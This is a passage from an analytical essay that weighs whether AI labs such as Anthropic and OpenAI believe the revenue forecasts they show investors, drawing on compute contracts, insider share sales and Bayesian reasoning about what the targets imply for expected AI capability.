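In the same interview he claimed that OpenAI's revenue was "well more" than the $13 billion people were quoting for 2025. Revenue for the calendar year came to $13 billion, so if he meant that, he was wrong and the documents were right. If he meant the run rate, which was on its way to $20 billion, he was right, but many listeners will have misunderstood him. Either way, a podcast remark is weaker evidence of the revenue OpenAI plans on than a spreadsheet it gave to a lender.

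Much less is known about Anthropic's internal numbers, including whether its managers plan on the 2028 projection that bankers used. According to KSL, sources had told Reuters to expect a run rate of $100 billion by the end of 2026. To get there from $81 billion at the end of October, Anthropic would need to grow by about 11% a month, and it grew by 14% in October. Nobody has reported whether managers privately expected more.

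Leaks about internal outlooks come mostly from companies that are having a bad quarter, because employees and investors rarely go to journalists when sales are above plan. Reporters have published accounts of missed internal targets at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, which was beating its investor forecasts for most of 2026 and was probably beating its internal ones too. Any gap between Anthropic's internal and investor figures was therefore likely to stay hidden, so the lack of reports doesn't show that its two sets of figures are closer together than OpenAI's.

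No internal revenue forecast is public for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that xAI's forecast for investors was about $500 million of revenue that year. Its third-quarter revenue was $107 million, well behind that pace. xAI may have believed the forecast and sold less than it hoped, or it may never have believed it.

Court cases could provide better evidence, and Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business made many of OpenAI's private papers public. The exhibits reporters quoted most were emails and diary entries from the company's first years, before it had a product to sell. In a 2018 email, Musk told the founders that they needed billions of dollars a year. That was a forecast of costs, and it shows that OpenAI's leaders understood early on that they would have to raise enormous sums. None of the widely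 reported exhibits compares an internal revenue forecast with one that investors saw at the same time, the comparison that exposed Theranos.

### How to read a gap

Managers use some internal numbers, such as sales quotas, for purposes other than forecasting. In December 2025, The Information reported that fewer than a fifth of the salespeople in one American unit of Microsoft's cloud business had met a goal of raising customers' spending on an AI product by 50%. Microsoft then halved that goal for the following year. The company replied that it hadn't lowered its overall quotas for AI, and that the article had confused growth with sales quotas. A finance team that knows most salespeople will miss a 50% goal has no reason to use it as a forecast, so missing the quota doesn't show that the company told investors something false.

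Spending plans can differ from expectations for another reason. A lab that rents too little computing power loses customers, and one that rents too much pays for machines that sit idle. Suppose each dollar of demand that it can't serve costs it u, and each dollar of capacity that it can't sell costs it o. On average it loses least by planning for the revenue level R at which

P(revenue ≤ R) = u / (u + o)

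Shopkeepers face the same choice when they order stock, and operations researchers call it the newsvendor problem.

The managers of the invented lab from the first section think 2028 revenue is as likely to be above $40 billion as below it and has a one-in-ten chance of reaching $70 billion. If having too little computing power costs three times as much as having too much, they should rent enough for about $54 billion of revenue, which they think they have only a one-in-four chance of exceeding. If hiring too many people costs three times as much as hiring too few, they should hire for about $30 billion. The same beliefs would then lead to two internal plans, one 80% higher than the other, and neither would match the revenue the managers expect.

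Suppose they honestly tell investors to expect $40 billion. A leaked hiring plan would make that forecast look inflated by a third, while a leaked computing plan would make it look deliberately low. Outsiders therefore can't draw conclusions from an internal number without knowing what it was for, and press reports rarely include that information.

When a company's internal figure is higher than the one it showed investors, it is unlikely to have inflated its forecast. Either it sets ambitious goals to push its staff, or it shows investors a low figure that it can beat. The survey by Call and colleagues found that the second practice is common among listed companies.

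A lower internal figure is more suspicious, but it may be a cautious budget, or investors may have been given a clearly labelled best case. The suspicion becomes serious when both figures cover the same period, use the same accounting, date from the same month, and were each presented as what the company expected. The size of the gap also matters. Theranos's two figures for 2015 differed by a factor of more than twelve, which cautious budgeting could not explain. On the least favourable reading, OpenAI's figures for the end of 2026 differ by 11%, which a change of mind in November could easily explain.

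A match between a lab's internal plan and the numbers it shows investors is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. Executives who have talked themselves into a forecast will use it everywhere. Those who know it is too high have good reason not to write down a lower one, because a prosecutor or an angry investor would look for a second set of numbers. They might put the inflated figure into the official plan and hedge in ways that leave less of a record, such as delaying hires or negotiating the right to cancel a computing contract.

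## Do the labs' bets match their stated expectations?

Outsiders can try to work out what a lab's managers believe from the risks they take. An executive can put a forecast she privately doubts into every internal plan without risking any money, but signing a ten-year computing contract does put money at risk.

Suppose a contract gains a lab G if revenue reaches a certain level and loses it L if revenue falls short. A manager who cares about the average result will sign if she thinks the chance of success is above

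L / (G + L)

If a lab could gain $30 billion or lose $10 billion on a contract, a manager who signs it must put the chance of success above 25%. A manager who is 30% confident would sign the same contract as one who is 95% confident, so outsiders can infer only the minimum confidence needed to sign. To calculate that minimum, they also need to know how much the lab would lose, which can be far less than the contract's headline value.

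### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's prospectus lists $900.9 billion of commitments. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The table shows the contracts whose exit terms are best known. The cloud minimums come from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), and most of the other terms come from Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

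| Supplier | Amount | Ends | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud services | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | After a serious breach, or for any part Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
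| Google's TPU chips, from several providers | $125 billion to $150 billion, estimated | 2031 | Payments depend on what the providers deliver |

The $900.9 billion doesn't include the TPU estimate. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts, about half of the prospectus total, as non-cancelable. The three cloud minimums make up $276.2 billion of that. Most of the rest is probably equipment that Anthropic leases from the chip company Broadcom, which Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026) puts at $161.2 billion.

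The SpaceX contracts are a much smaller bet than they look. They will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, but once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, Anthropic can leave for about $9 billion, or roughly three months' payments. SpaceX can leave on the same terms.

A lab that bought too much computing power could try renting the excess to a competitor, as SpaceX has done. A passage from SpaceX's filing, quoted by Willison (2026), describes renting capacity to Anthropic in the Colossus data centres, which SpaceX also uses for its Grok models. But if demand for AI fell everywhere, many companies would have spare capacity at once, and the lab would recover little of its money.

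Anthropic's suppliers also finance part of the bill. Broadcom will accept notes, which are promises to pay later, for up to $42 billion of the rent Anthropic owes it (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more and Amazon up to $15 billion, both with conditions. Google can reduce its commitment by up to half if it buys stock in the listing. This financing totals at most $77 billion, or 17% of what Anthropic owes by the end of 2030.

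Google can delay its funding if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months falls below agreed targets. Anthropic says it has beaten those targets so far. The targets would be better evidence of Anthropic's expectations than a slide for investors, because missing one could cost it money. Anthropic presumably bargained for low targets, so its managers probably expected more revenue than the targets required. But the company blacked out the figures in the published contract.

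### How much revenue the contracts need

Anthropic's bets closely match its revenue projection. After the first year, its computing commitments average about $117 billion a year through 2030, which is 60% of the $195 billion of revenue it projected for 2028. By Sean's figures, computing cost it 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that ratio, a company with $200 billion of revenue would use about as much computing as Anthropic has contracted for.

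The match may be partly coincidence, because the ratio changes quickly. Computing cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The average also doesn't show how the payments are spread over the years. If they rise steadily, the 2028 bill will be below $117 billion.

Anthropic could also pay for this computing without reaching its projection. If revenue stayed at October's run rate of $81 billion a year, the company would take in about $344 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030. It would owe $452 billion under its contracts and about $130 billion in other costs at the third quarter's pace, leaving a gap of nearly $240 billion. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its listing and the private share sale alongside it raised more than $100 billion.

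Anthropic could barely pay its bills through 2030 with no growth at all, and it would have spent almost everything it had and still owe about $449 billion for later years. Its managers must have expected growth when they signed these contracts, but they needn't have expected $195 billion in 2028. They signed many of the contracts before the listing, when the company had less money in reserve.

Most customers have made no matching promise to Anthropic. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

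### Amodei on buying too much

Dario Amodei explained his thinking on this risk in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's revenue run rate had grown about tenfold a year and stood at roughly $10 billion. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. But a lab has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, so Amodei had to choose how much computing to buy for 2027 without knowing whether the growth would last.

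He said he couldn't buy $1 trillion a year of computing, even though part of him wondered whether revenue would keep growing tenfold a year. If revenue came to $800 billion instead, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". If revenue grew fivefold a year, the company would have $250 billion of revenue and the same $1 trillion bill. "If you're off by only a year, you destroy yourselves," he told Patel. So he had bought enough computing for revenue in the hundreds of billions, and accepted that he might have to turn customers away.

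Patel objected that such caution better suits someone who thinks AI is ten years from earning trillions of dollars. Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. The purchases alone can't show how much revenue a lab expects, because a manager who fears bankruptcy may buy the same amount as one who expects less revenue.

According to EconoTimes's article on the commitments, Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it had about a nine-in-ten chance of beating. If the hypothetical managers described earlier did the same, they would buy enough computing for about $23 billion of revenue, even though their median forecast was $40 billion. An outsider who inferred their forecast directly from their contracts would guess far too low.

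In the interview Amodei sounded less cautious, telling Patel that Anthropic had bought enough computing power to "capture pretty strong upside worlds". Both statements can be true, because a lab that buys only what it could afford in a bad year can still meet higher demand in a good one by moving computing power from research to customers. Amodei gave a simplified example in which a lab pays $100 billion a year for computing. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half goes to research. If demand rises by a third, the lab can shift some of the research computing to customers and bring in $200 billion. If demand falls by 40%, revenue drops to $90 billion and the lab loses $10 billion.

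Later events fit his account. Anthropic ran short of computing power in 2026 as its run rate climbed towards $100 billion, close to the tenfold growth he had declined to buy for. In May it started renting computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and it later more than doubled that. The shortage shows that Anthropic hadn't bet on its most hopeful scenario, but it would also have run short if its managers had expected slower growth. The best case it showed investors in January implied a run rate of only about $32 billion by December.

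Anthropic's bets grew along with its forecasts. It signed its large contracts with Google, Amazon and Broadcom in March and April 2026, when sales were far above the January forecast, and by August it had raised its revenue projection for 2028 to about $195 billion. Managers who sincerely expected more revenue would both sign larger contracts and raise their projections. But Anthropic also had to raise money to pay for the contracts, which gave it a new reason to show investors a high figure.

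Patel also asked about Anthropic's plan, as told to investors, to become profitable in 2028. Amodei called such figures "our attempt to do the best we can with investors" and stressed how uncertain they were. This is a claim that the figures are sincere, but he could easily make it even if they weren't. He also said that some other companies "have not written down the spreadsheet" and don't understand their risks. He didn't name them, and he gains if investors think his rivals are reckless.

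### OpenAI's "forward bet"

AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI, including upper limits that OpenAI may never reach. About $300 billion is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Amazon has $248 billion across OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic's minimum is $110 billion, so OpenAI's share is probably $138 billion. OpenAI has published no prospectus, and nobody has disclosed the cancellation terms for most of these contracts, so outsiders can't say how much of the total is binding.

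In late 2025 the usual figure for OpenAI's spending commitments was $1.4 trillion, more than 100 times its revenue that year. On his podcast, Brad Gerstner, whose investment firm owned shares in OpenAI, asked Sam Altman how the company could afford that. Altman answered that revenue was growing steeply and that "we are taking a forward bet that it's going to continue to grow" (quoted by Ma). He was counting on ChatGPT and other businesses, including renting out computing power, selling consumer devices and using AI to automate science.

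Altman also told Gerstner, "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer," and added that plenty of people would love to buy them, according to Fortune (2025). That was probably true, so he risked almost nothing by making the offer, and it is weak evidence of what he believed. An offer to buy the shares with his own money would have been a real bet. He also said he would love to see short sellers lose money on OpenAI, but he risked nothing by saying so, because the shares weren't publicly traded. By December 2026, OpenAI was struggling to complete a smaller funding round, which would have made his promise to Gerstner harder to keep.

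Amodei talked mostly about the risk of buying too much computing power, while Altman warned that revenue could fall short if OpenAI bought too little. The table compares each lab's computing with its forecast revenue. For OpenAI, it uses the July 2026 presentation and assumes that revenue grows steadily to $350 billion in 2030. For Anthropic, it assumes that revenue reaches $195 billion in 2028 and then stops growing.

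| | OpenAI, 2026 to 2030 | Anthropic, October 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast revenue | About $760 billion | About $705 billion |
| Computing | $856 billion planned, with infrastructure | $452 billion contracted |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 113% | 64% |

These figures exaggerate how much bolder OpenAI is than Anthropic. OpenAI's figure includes all its planned spending, while Anthropic's includes only signed contracts, and Anthropic will probably sign more before 2030. Still, OpenAI planned to spend more on computing than it expected to earn. It can do that only if investors and partners provide the rest, and they would bear much of the loss if the revenue never came.

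The clearest example is Oracle, which is raising the money for the data centres that OpenAI has agreed to use, including $20 billion in November 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle said it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI", some of it from its own vendors. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe that money and have to find another tenant.

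### When somebody else bears the loss

Suppose a lab signs a contract for $100 billion of computing. If demand arrives, the lab's shareholders gain $300 billion after all costs. If it doesn't, the $100 billion is wasted. The lab runs out of money after paying $20 billion, so its shareholders lose that $20 billion and its suppliers and lenders lose the other $80 billion.

| | Gain if it succeeds | Loss if it fails | Worth signing above |
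|---|---|---|---|
| All parties together | $300 billion | $100 billion | 25% |
| Shareholders alone | $300 billion | $20 billion | 6.25% |

If the chance of success is 10%, the contract is a bad bet overall, because shareholders gain $12 billion on average but suppliers and lenders lose $72 billion. Managers who act for the shareholders will still sign it. Signing a $100 billion contract therefore shows only that they put the chance of success above 6.25%, even though it seems to show great confidence.

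Suppliers understand this and try to protect themselves. Broadcom's notes carry 9% interest, and the rate rises to 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. A careful supplier wouldn't sign the example contract if it thought the chance of success was 10%. But suppliers know less about demand than the lab does, and they may rely on its forecast. OpenAI prepared its July presentation for a computing deal, so a supplier's decision to sign after reading it wouldn't be an independent judgment of demand.

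A lab with a valuable business has more to lose from a failed contract. If the failure also destroyed $200 billion of value in the rest of the lab, shareholders would lose $220 billion, and they should sign only if the chance of success was above 42%. This is the bankruptcy that Amodei described. The risk of it makes Anthropic's contracts better evidence of confidence than the capped-loss example suggests, since the company was valued at about $1.5 trillion and had plenty of cash for suppliers to claim. But only the value that the contract itself destroys should count, because if demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic's shares would lose most of their value whether or not it had rented too many servers.

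OpenAI is probably closer to the capped-loss example, because it depends more on other people's money. Its finance chief reportedly worried about paying for future contracts, which suggests that at least one executive took the possibility of failure seriously.

### What founders and staff do with their shares

People inside a lab also make bets with their own money. If they thought the lab's forecasts were far too high and that investors believed those forecasts, they should want to sell their shares.

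Anthropic's founders sold only about 1.5% of their shares in the listing. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 23.6 million shares from existing holders. At the midpoint of the price range, these were worth $1.75 billion, or exactly $250 million for each founder, which suggests the founders chose a round sum of cash and calculated the number of shares from it.

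Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a separate share that has no economic value. Their decision to keep the rest of their stake is better evidence of confidence than it would be at most companies, where founders may keep shares for the votes. But selling a large part of a stake would have alarmed investors and lowered the price of the remaining shares, so even a founder with doubts had a reason not to sell.

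Staff had more freedom to sell. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) cites reports that about 5,300 Anthropic employees held $232 billion of equity, an average of nearly $44 million each. Directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former staff and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the $83 offer price. Nobody has published how many of them were sold.

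Even heavy selling wouldn't prove much, because an employee with $44 million in one company should usually sell some of it. A standard formula for an investor with a moderate dislike of risk gives the share of her wealth to keep in a stock:

expected yearly return above a safe investment ÷ volatility²

Even a very optimistic employee, who expects Anthropic's shares to beat safe investments by 20 percentage points a year with a volatility of 60%, should keep only about 56% of her wealth in them (0.20 ÷ 0.36) and sell the rest. Staff at the chip maker Cerebras had recently seen the danger of holding on, when the company's shares fell sharply in the six months after its listing, according to The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

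Tax is another reason to sell. Many technology companies pay staff in restricted stock units, which become shares when certain conditions are met, often including a stock market listing. The employee then owes income tax on the shares' full value, and a highly paid Californian may owe about half. If she receives $10 million of shares and has little other money, she has to sell around $5 million of them whatever she thinks of the revenue forecast.

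Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. The exhibits to the company's prospectus include a donation-matching agreement and two agreements that let Amodei vote shares held by charities. A charity usually has to sell shares before it can spend the money, so its sales aren't evidence of what insiders expect.

Sales by OpenAI's staff are just as hard to interpret. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, although the company had allowed sales of about $10 billion. Less than a year later, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The sellers may have doubted the company's prospects, in which case investors later disagreed with them, but they may equally have been optimists who wanted cash, for example to buy a house.

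A *lock-up* is an agreement that stops insiders from selling shares for a while after a listing. Anthropic considered longer lock-ups than usual while planning to let existing shareholders sell in the offering, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. The final terms release about 1.3 billion shares in four stages between December 15, 2026, and February 2, 2027. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after the company reports its 2026 results, and the rest become available over the following year.

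These terms give insiders a reason to care about results in 2026 and 2027, but little reason to make the 2028 forecast accurate. Anthropic won't report that year's revenue until early 2029, and by then anyone covered by the lock-up will have had more than a year to sell. Investors will at least be able to see when the most senior insiders sell, because directors and officers of listed American companies normally have to report their trades within two business days.

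Pay can push forecasts in either direction. An executive who earns a bonus for meeting a revenue target wants a low target, while one who can soon sell stock wants investors to expect high revenue. Stock options also cap an employee's loss. She gains if the company grows enormously and loses only the option if it doesn't, so she may happily accept options in place of salary even if she thinks the lab will probably miss its target.

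## What can a target reveal about how capable insiders expect AI to become?

Even a sincere revenue target depends on much more than what AI will be able to do, though some people read the labs' targets as clues to what insiders have seen. They might infer, for example, that if OpenAI expects $350 billion of revenue in 2030, its researchers expect AI to do most office work by then.

### From capability to revenue

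A lab's revenue from selling AI as labour is roughly

revenue = W × a × p × m

W is what the world pays people each year for work that AI can do equally well. a is the fraction of that work customers have handed to AI, p is the price of AI, after competition, as a fraction of the wages it replaces, and m is the lab's share of the market. Two hypothetical labs can disagree completely about W and still show investors the same revenue target for 2030.

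| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Wages for work AI can do | $20 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Fraction handed to AI | 35% | 70% |
| Price, compared with wages | 20% | 50% |
| Lab's market share | 25% | 50% |
| Revenue | $350 billion | $350 billion |

Managers at Lab A expect AI to do most office work, but they think big companies will take years to reorganize around it and that several rivals will push prices down. Managers at Lab B expect AI to stay useful mainly for programming and routine paperwork. They also expect customers to adopt it quickly and only one other lab to be a serious competitor.

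An outsider who knows the target knows only the product of the four numbers. Suppose she is unsure about each by a factor of three in either direction, and her errors are unrelated. Learning the product removes a quarter of the variance in her estimate of W on a logarithmic scale. This only narrows her uncertainty about W from a factor of 3 to a factor of about 2.6 (3 to the power √¾).

Computing power limits the revenue a lab can expect, because the lab can't sell work that it has no servers to do. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion. At that ratio, either invented lab would need about $169 billion of computing in 2030. A lab that had reserved only $100 billion should forecast about $207 billion of revenue, however capable its researchers expect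 AI to be, unless better models let it charge more for the same computing.

Revenue can also keep growing after AI stops improving. You and Bye consider a case in which the two leading labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year and AI then stops improving in August 2027. They argue that AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, because many customers would not yet have adopted the existing technology. A lab could therefore believe in a $350 billion target while expecting little further progress.

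### Is $350 billion too little?

In 2025 OpenAI was forecasting about $174 billion of revenue for 2030, slightly more than Facebook's owner, Meta, took in during 2024. Participants in an online discussion of AI forecasts found this hard to reconcile with talk of AI agents replacing whole industries. Office workers earn many trillions of dollars a year, so a company that expected to do most of their work, even for far less than they are paid, should forecast trillions in revenue. The later target of $350 billion only matches the 2024 revenue of Google's owner, Alphabet. On this argument, either OpenAI doesn't expect such capable AI by 2030 or it isn't showing investors what it expects.

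In Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim*, however, the forecasting company FutureSearch called the forecast of $125 billion by 2029 "plausible in theory but highly implausible in practice". It related the forecast to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress at a leading lab runs out of control.

That scenario combines very capable AI with modest sales. *Finance and AI Timelines* points out that the scenario has a lab worth $1 trillion and data-centre investment of half a trillion dollars a year, but only $26 billion of revenue. It criticizes this as unrealistic and argues that Wall Street implicitly expects a different future. But the figures don't contradict each other, because investors can pay for revenue they expect after the forecast ends.

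One reply to the argument that the targets are too low is that finance teams are cautious. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030, and a 50% chance that customers would then adopt it in time. That gives a 30% chance of, say, $3 trillion in revenue, and she expects about $250 billion otherwise. Her probability-weighted average is more than $1 trillion, but $250 billion is still the most likely result, so she can honestly present it as her base case. The reply works only if she thinks the $3 trillion outcome is less likely than not. If she thought it was 70% likely and still presented $250 billion as her expectation, she would be setting the figure low on purpose.

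Slow adoption is a good reason for such caution. If an AI system can do three-quarters of a job, somebody still has to do the rest, check the work and define the next task. Companies have to reorganize before they save much money, and some will wait for regulators or insurers. Those delays could easily last beyond 2030 even if the technology is ready in 2028.

Price competition could also keep revenue low. Bao 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元*, reports that OpenAI cut its prices sharply to win business customers, who could also choose Anthropic or cheap models that anyone can download. If five labs can do an accountant's work equally well, and there is enough computing to meet demand, customers will pay little more than the cost of the computing. But when computing is short, as it was for Anthropic in 2026, customers bid against each other and the price stays up.

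Even without a price war, the labs may keep only a small part of what AI is worth. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations as profit, and that most of the rest went to consumers. Lab A's $350 billion is 1.75% of the $20 trillion of wages. The comparison is rough, because a lab pays for computing out of its revenue and would need more than 2.2% in sales to keep 2.2% in profit, but it makes a target in the hundreds of billions look less strange. A lab's partners also want a share, and some become rivals. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes Microsoft gaining the freedom to compete directly with OpenAI.

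The most cynical reply is that labs choose figures that investors will accept. An investor who has studied Google and Facebook can imagine a company growing somewhat faster than they did, but might reject a target of $3 trillion. A lab would then show $350 billion whether it privately expected $350 billion or $3 trillion. Mowshowitz found similar caution in Anthropic's prospectus, which he thought the company had written to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

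This explanation was more convincing in 2025, when Battelle and others were ridiculing a forecast of $129 billion. By November 2026, Goldman's forecast of Anthropic's 2030 revenue was almost twice OpenAI's target, though Anthropic was growing faster. And if OpenAI adjusts its revenue forecasts to please investors, it may also adjust its predictions of very capable AI, since investors hear both.

The path of OpenAI's forecast gives a little more information than its end point. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, it would total about $760 billion over the five years. The total would be lower if the growth rate rose every year, as it might if OpenAI expected AI to transform office work late in the decade. Bao reports a total of about $840 billion, so OpenAI must expect much of the growth to come early. (With that total, planned computing spending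 is about 102% of forecast revenue, rather than the 113% that steady growth implied.) Early growth is only mild evidence against a forecast built around a late transformation, because finance teams commonly assume that growth will slow whatever the company sells.

### How far a target should move an outsider

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. If H is the hypothesis that insiders expect AI to do most office work by 2030, and E is the evidence, then

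P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]

Suppose an outsider starts with even odds on H. She thinks a lab whose insiders hold this belief would show investors a $350 billion target 80% of the time, and a lab whose insiders don't would do so 60% of the time. Seeing the target raises her probability of H only from 50% to 57% (0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.30)). The table repeats the calculation for other evidence. All the likelihoods are invented to illustrate the method.

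| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if insiders hold the belief | Chance if they don't | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor target of $350 billion | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Internal plan for $350 billion, not written for investors | 70% | 20% | 78% |
| Investor target of $3 trillion | 5% | 0.1% | 98% |
| No investor target of $3 trillion | 95% | 99.9% | 49% |

The investor target is weak evidence because a lab has many other reasons to show it: it may need the money, or expect to do well from advertising. The internal plan is stronger evidence because managers who expected only modest progress would seldom hire staff and rent servers for $350 billion of sales. The ratio of the two chances, which matters most, is 1.33 for the investor target and 3.5 for the plan. If the outsider had started at 20%, the target alone would have raised her estimate to 25%, and the plan alone would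 have raised it to 47%.

She can multiply the two ratios only if the plan and the target are separate pieces of evidence. Doing so would take her from 50% to 82%. If the finance team copied the investor figure into the plan, she has seen the same evidence twice and should stay near 57%.

The last row of the table puts the argument about missing trillions in numbers. If labs that hold the belief would rarely show investors a $3 trillion target, the absence of one is almost no evidence against the belief. If they would show one 60% of the time, its absence would lower her probability from 50% to 29%. So the disagreement is about how willing a lab would be to show investors an outlandish figure that it believed.

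A similar problem arises when people extrapolate the labs' revenue until it makes up a large part of the world economy, and conclude that AI must by then be able to do almost anything. Revenue could hardly reach $10 trillion within a few years unless AI could do a very wide range of work. Anyone who confidently expects that revenue has already assumed the capability, so the extrapolation isn't independent evidence for it.

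### Better evidence, strongest first

A target's breakdown by product reveals more than its total, because each product depends on AI being able to do particular things. OpenAI has forecast that advertising will bring in more than a third of its revenue in 2030. Selling that many ads requires a huge audience for ChatGPT, but it doesn't require AI that can replace people at work. In mid-2025 Anthropic projected $15 billion from business subscriptions to Claude in 2027, and The Information doubted that Anthropic's coding tool would be strong enough to bring in that much. The same article noted that both labs' forecasts assumed growth would keep coming from their main existing products, which were ChatGPT subscriptions for OpenAI and direct access to models, sold to developers, for Anthropic.

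Forecasts of revenue from AI agents are a better test of what insiders expect. According to press reports in March 2025, OpenAI was considering prices from $2,000 a month for an agent that helps highly paid office workers to $20,000 a month for one that does PhD-level research. It reportedly expected agents to bring in 20 to 25% of its revenue in the long run. Nobody would pay $240,000 a year for a research agent that couldn't do a specialist's work, so a forecast that included many such sales would imply a belief that agents will be able to do that work.

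Those reports don't imply mass replacement of workers, though. A quarter of $350 billion is $87.5 billion, which would pay for about 3.6 million agents at the lowest price, while the United States alone has tens of millions of office workers. A lab can also invent product lines as easily as the total, which weakens them as evidence, though it has to keep them consistent with its staffing and prices.

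How a lab divides its computing power between research and serving customers is harder to fake. Research computing earns nothing until it produces a better model, so a lab that thought progress was nearly over would use more of its computing power to serve customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, only about $2 billion of it on running models for users. In Amodei's simplified example of a lab's finances, half the computing goes to research.

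If Anthropic had divided its computing that way in the second quarter of 2026, about $2.8 billion of computing would have produced $11.6 billion of sales. During a shortage, each extra $1 billion kept for research would have cost it about $4 billion in sales, so doing this only to feign confidence in AI would have been expensive. A lab that expected AI to take over much of AI research might even shift computing from customers to research, which could slow its revenue growth just as its researchers became more optimistic.

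This is weaker evidence than it appears, because competition also forces labs to do research. A lab that expects only modest improvements still has to match its rivals' models or lose its customers. I rank it below product lines for that reason and because labs seldom publish the division.

An outsider can also watch how a forecast changes after a lab releases a new model. Adoption habits and market structure change little in a few weeks, so a sudden revision is more likely to reflect what managers have learned about the model. In January 2026, some weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, its best-case revenue forecast for the year was only 20% higher than it had been the previous summer. Either its managers hadn't grasped how useful the model would be, or they knew but underestimated how quickly programmers would pay for it.

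OpenAI's annualized revenue rose about 20% in July 2026 as it released new models, according to Bao, and the cash it expected to need over five years fell from May's forecast. Bao attributes part of that change to better sales, so it is evidence about customers as much as about the models. In December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) reported unverified projections that became public after GPT-6.2 was poorly received. An outsider could learn about the model from the $105 billion figure only by comparing it with OpenAI's 2027 forecast from just before the release.

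A forecast revision would be most useful if it came during the weeks or months when researchers are testing a model that customers haven't seen. If a lab raised its 2030 revenue forecast then, and sales hadn't changed, the new model would be the most likely reason. No published forecast is dated precisely enough to check this.

Contracts sometimes mention capability directly. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI long included terms that would change once OpenAI built *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people. Press reports in December 2024 described a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. A profit forecast could meet that definition without showing whether anyone expected AI to replace workers such as accountants.

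Under revised terms announced in October 2025, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts verified OpenAI's claim to have built AGI. The share was reportedly 20%, so with $100 billion of yearly revenue, reaching AGI a year sooner could save OpenAI about $20 billion. A company that expected AGI soon should have fought harder to have revenue sharing end at AGI than one that thought AGI was decades away.

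However, OpenAI was negotiating many other things at once, including Microsoft's consent to its change of corporate structure, so outsiders can't tell what it gave up for each term. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI. The companies have since changed their agreement again, and Microsoft gave up exclusive access (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*), so the 2025 terms are evidence of what they thought in 2025.

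Dated research goals rank last as evidence because labs risk little by announcing them, but they have the advantage over revenue targets of naming the capability. In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but added that it might totally fail. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%.

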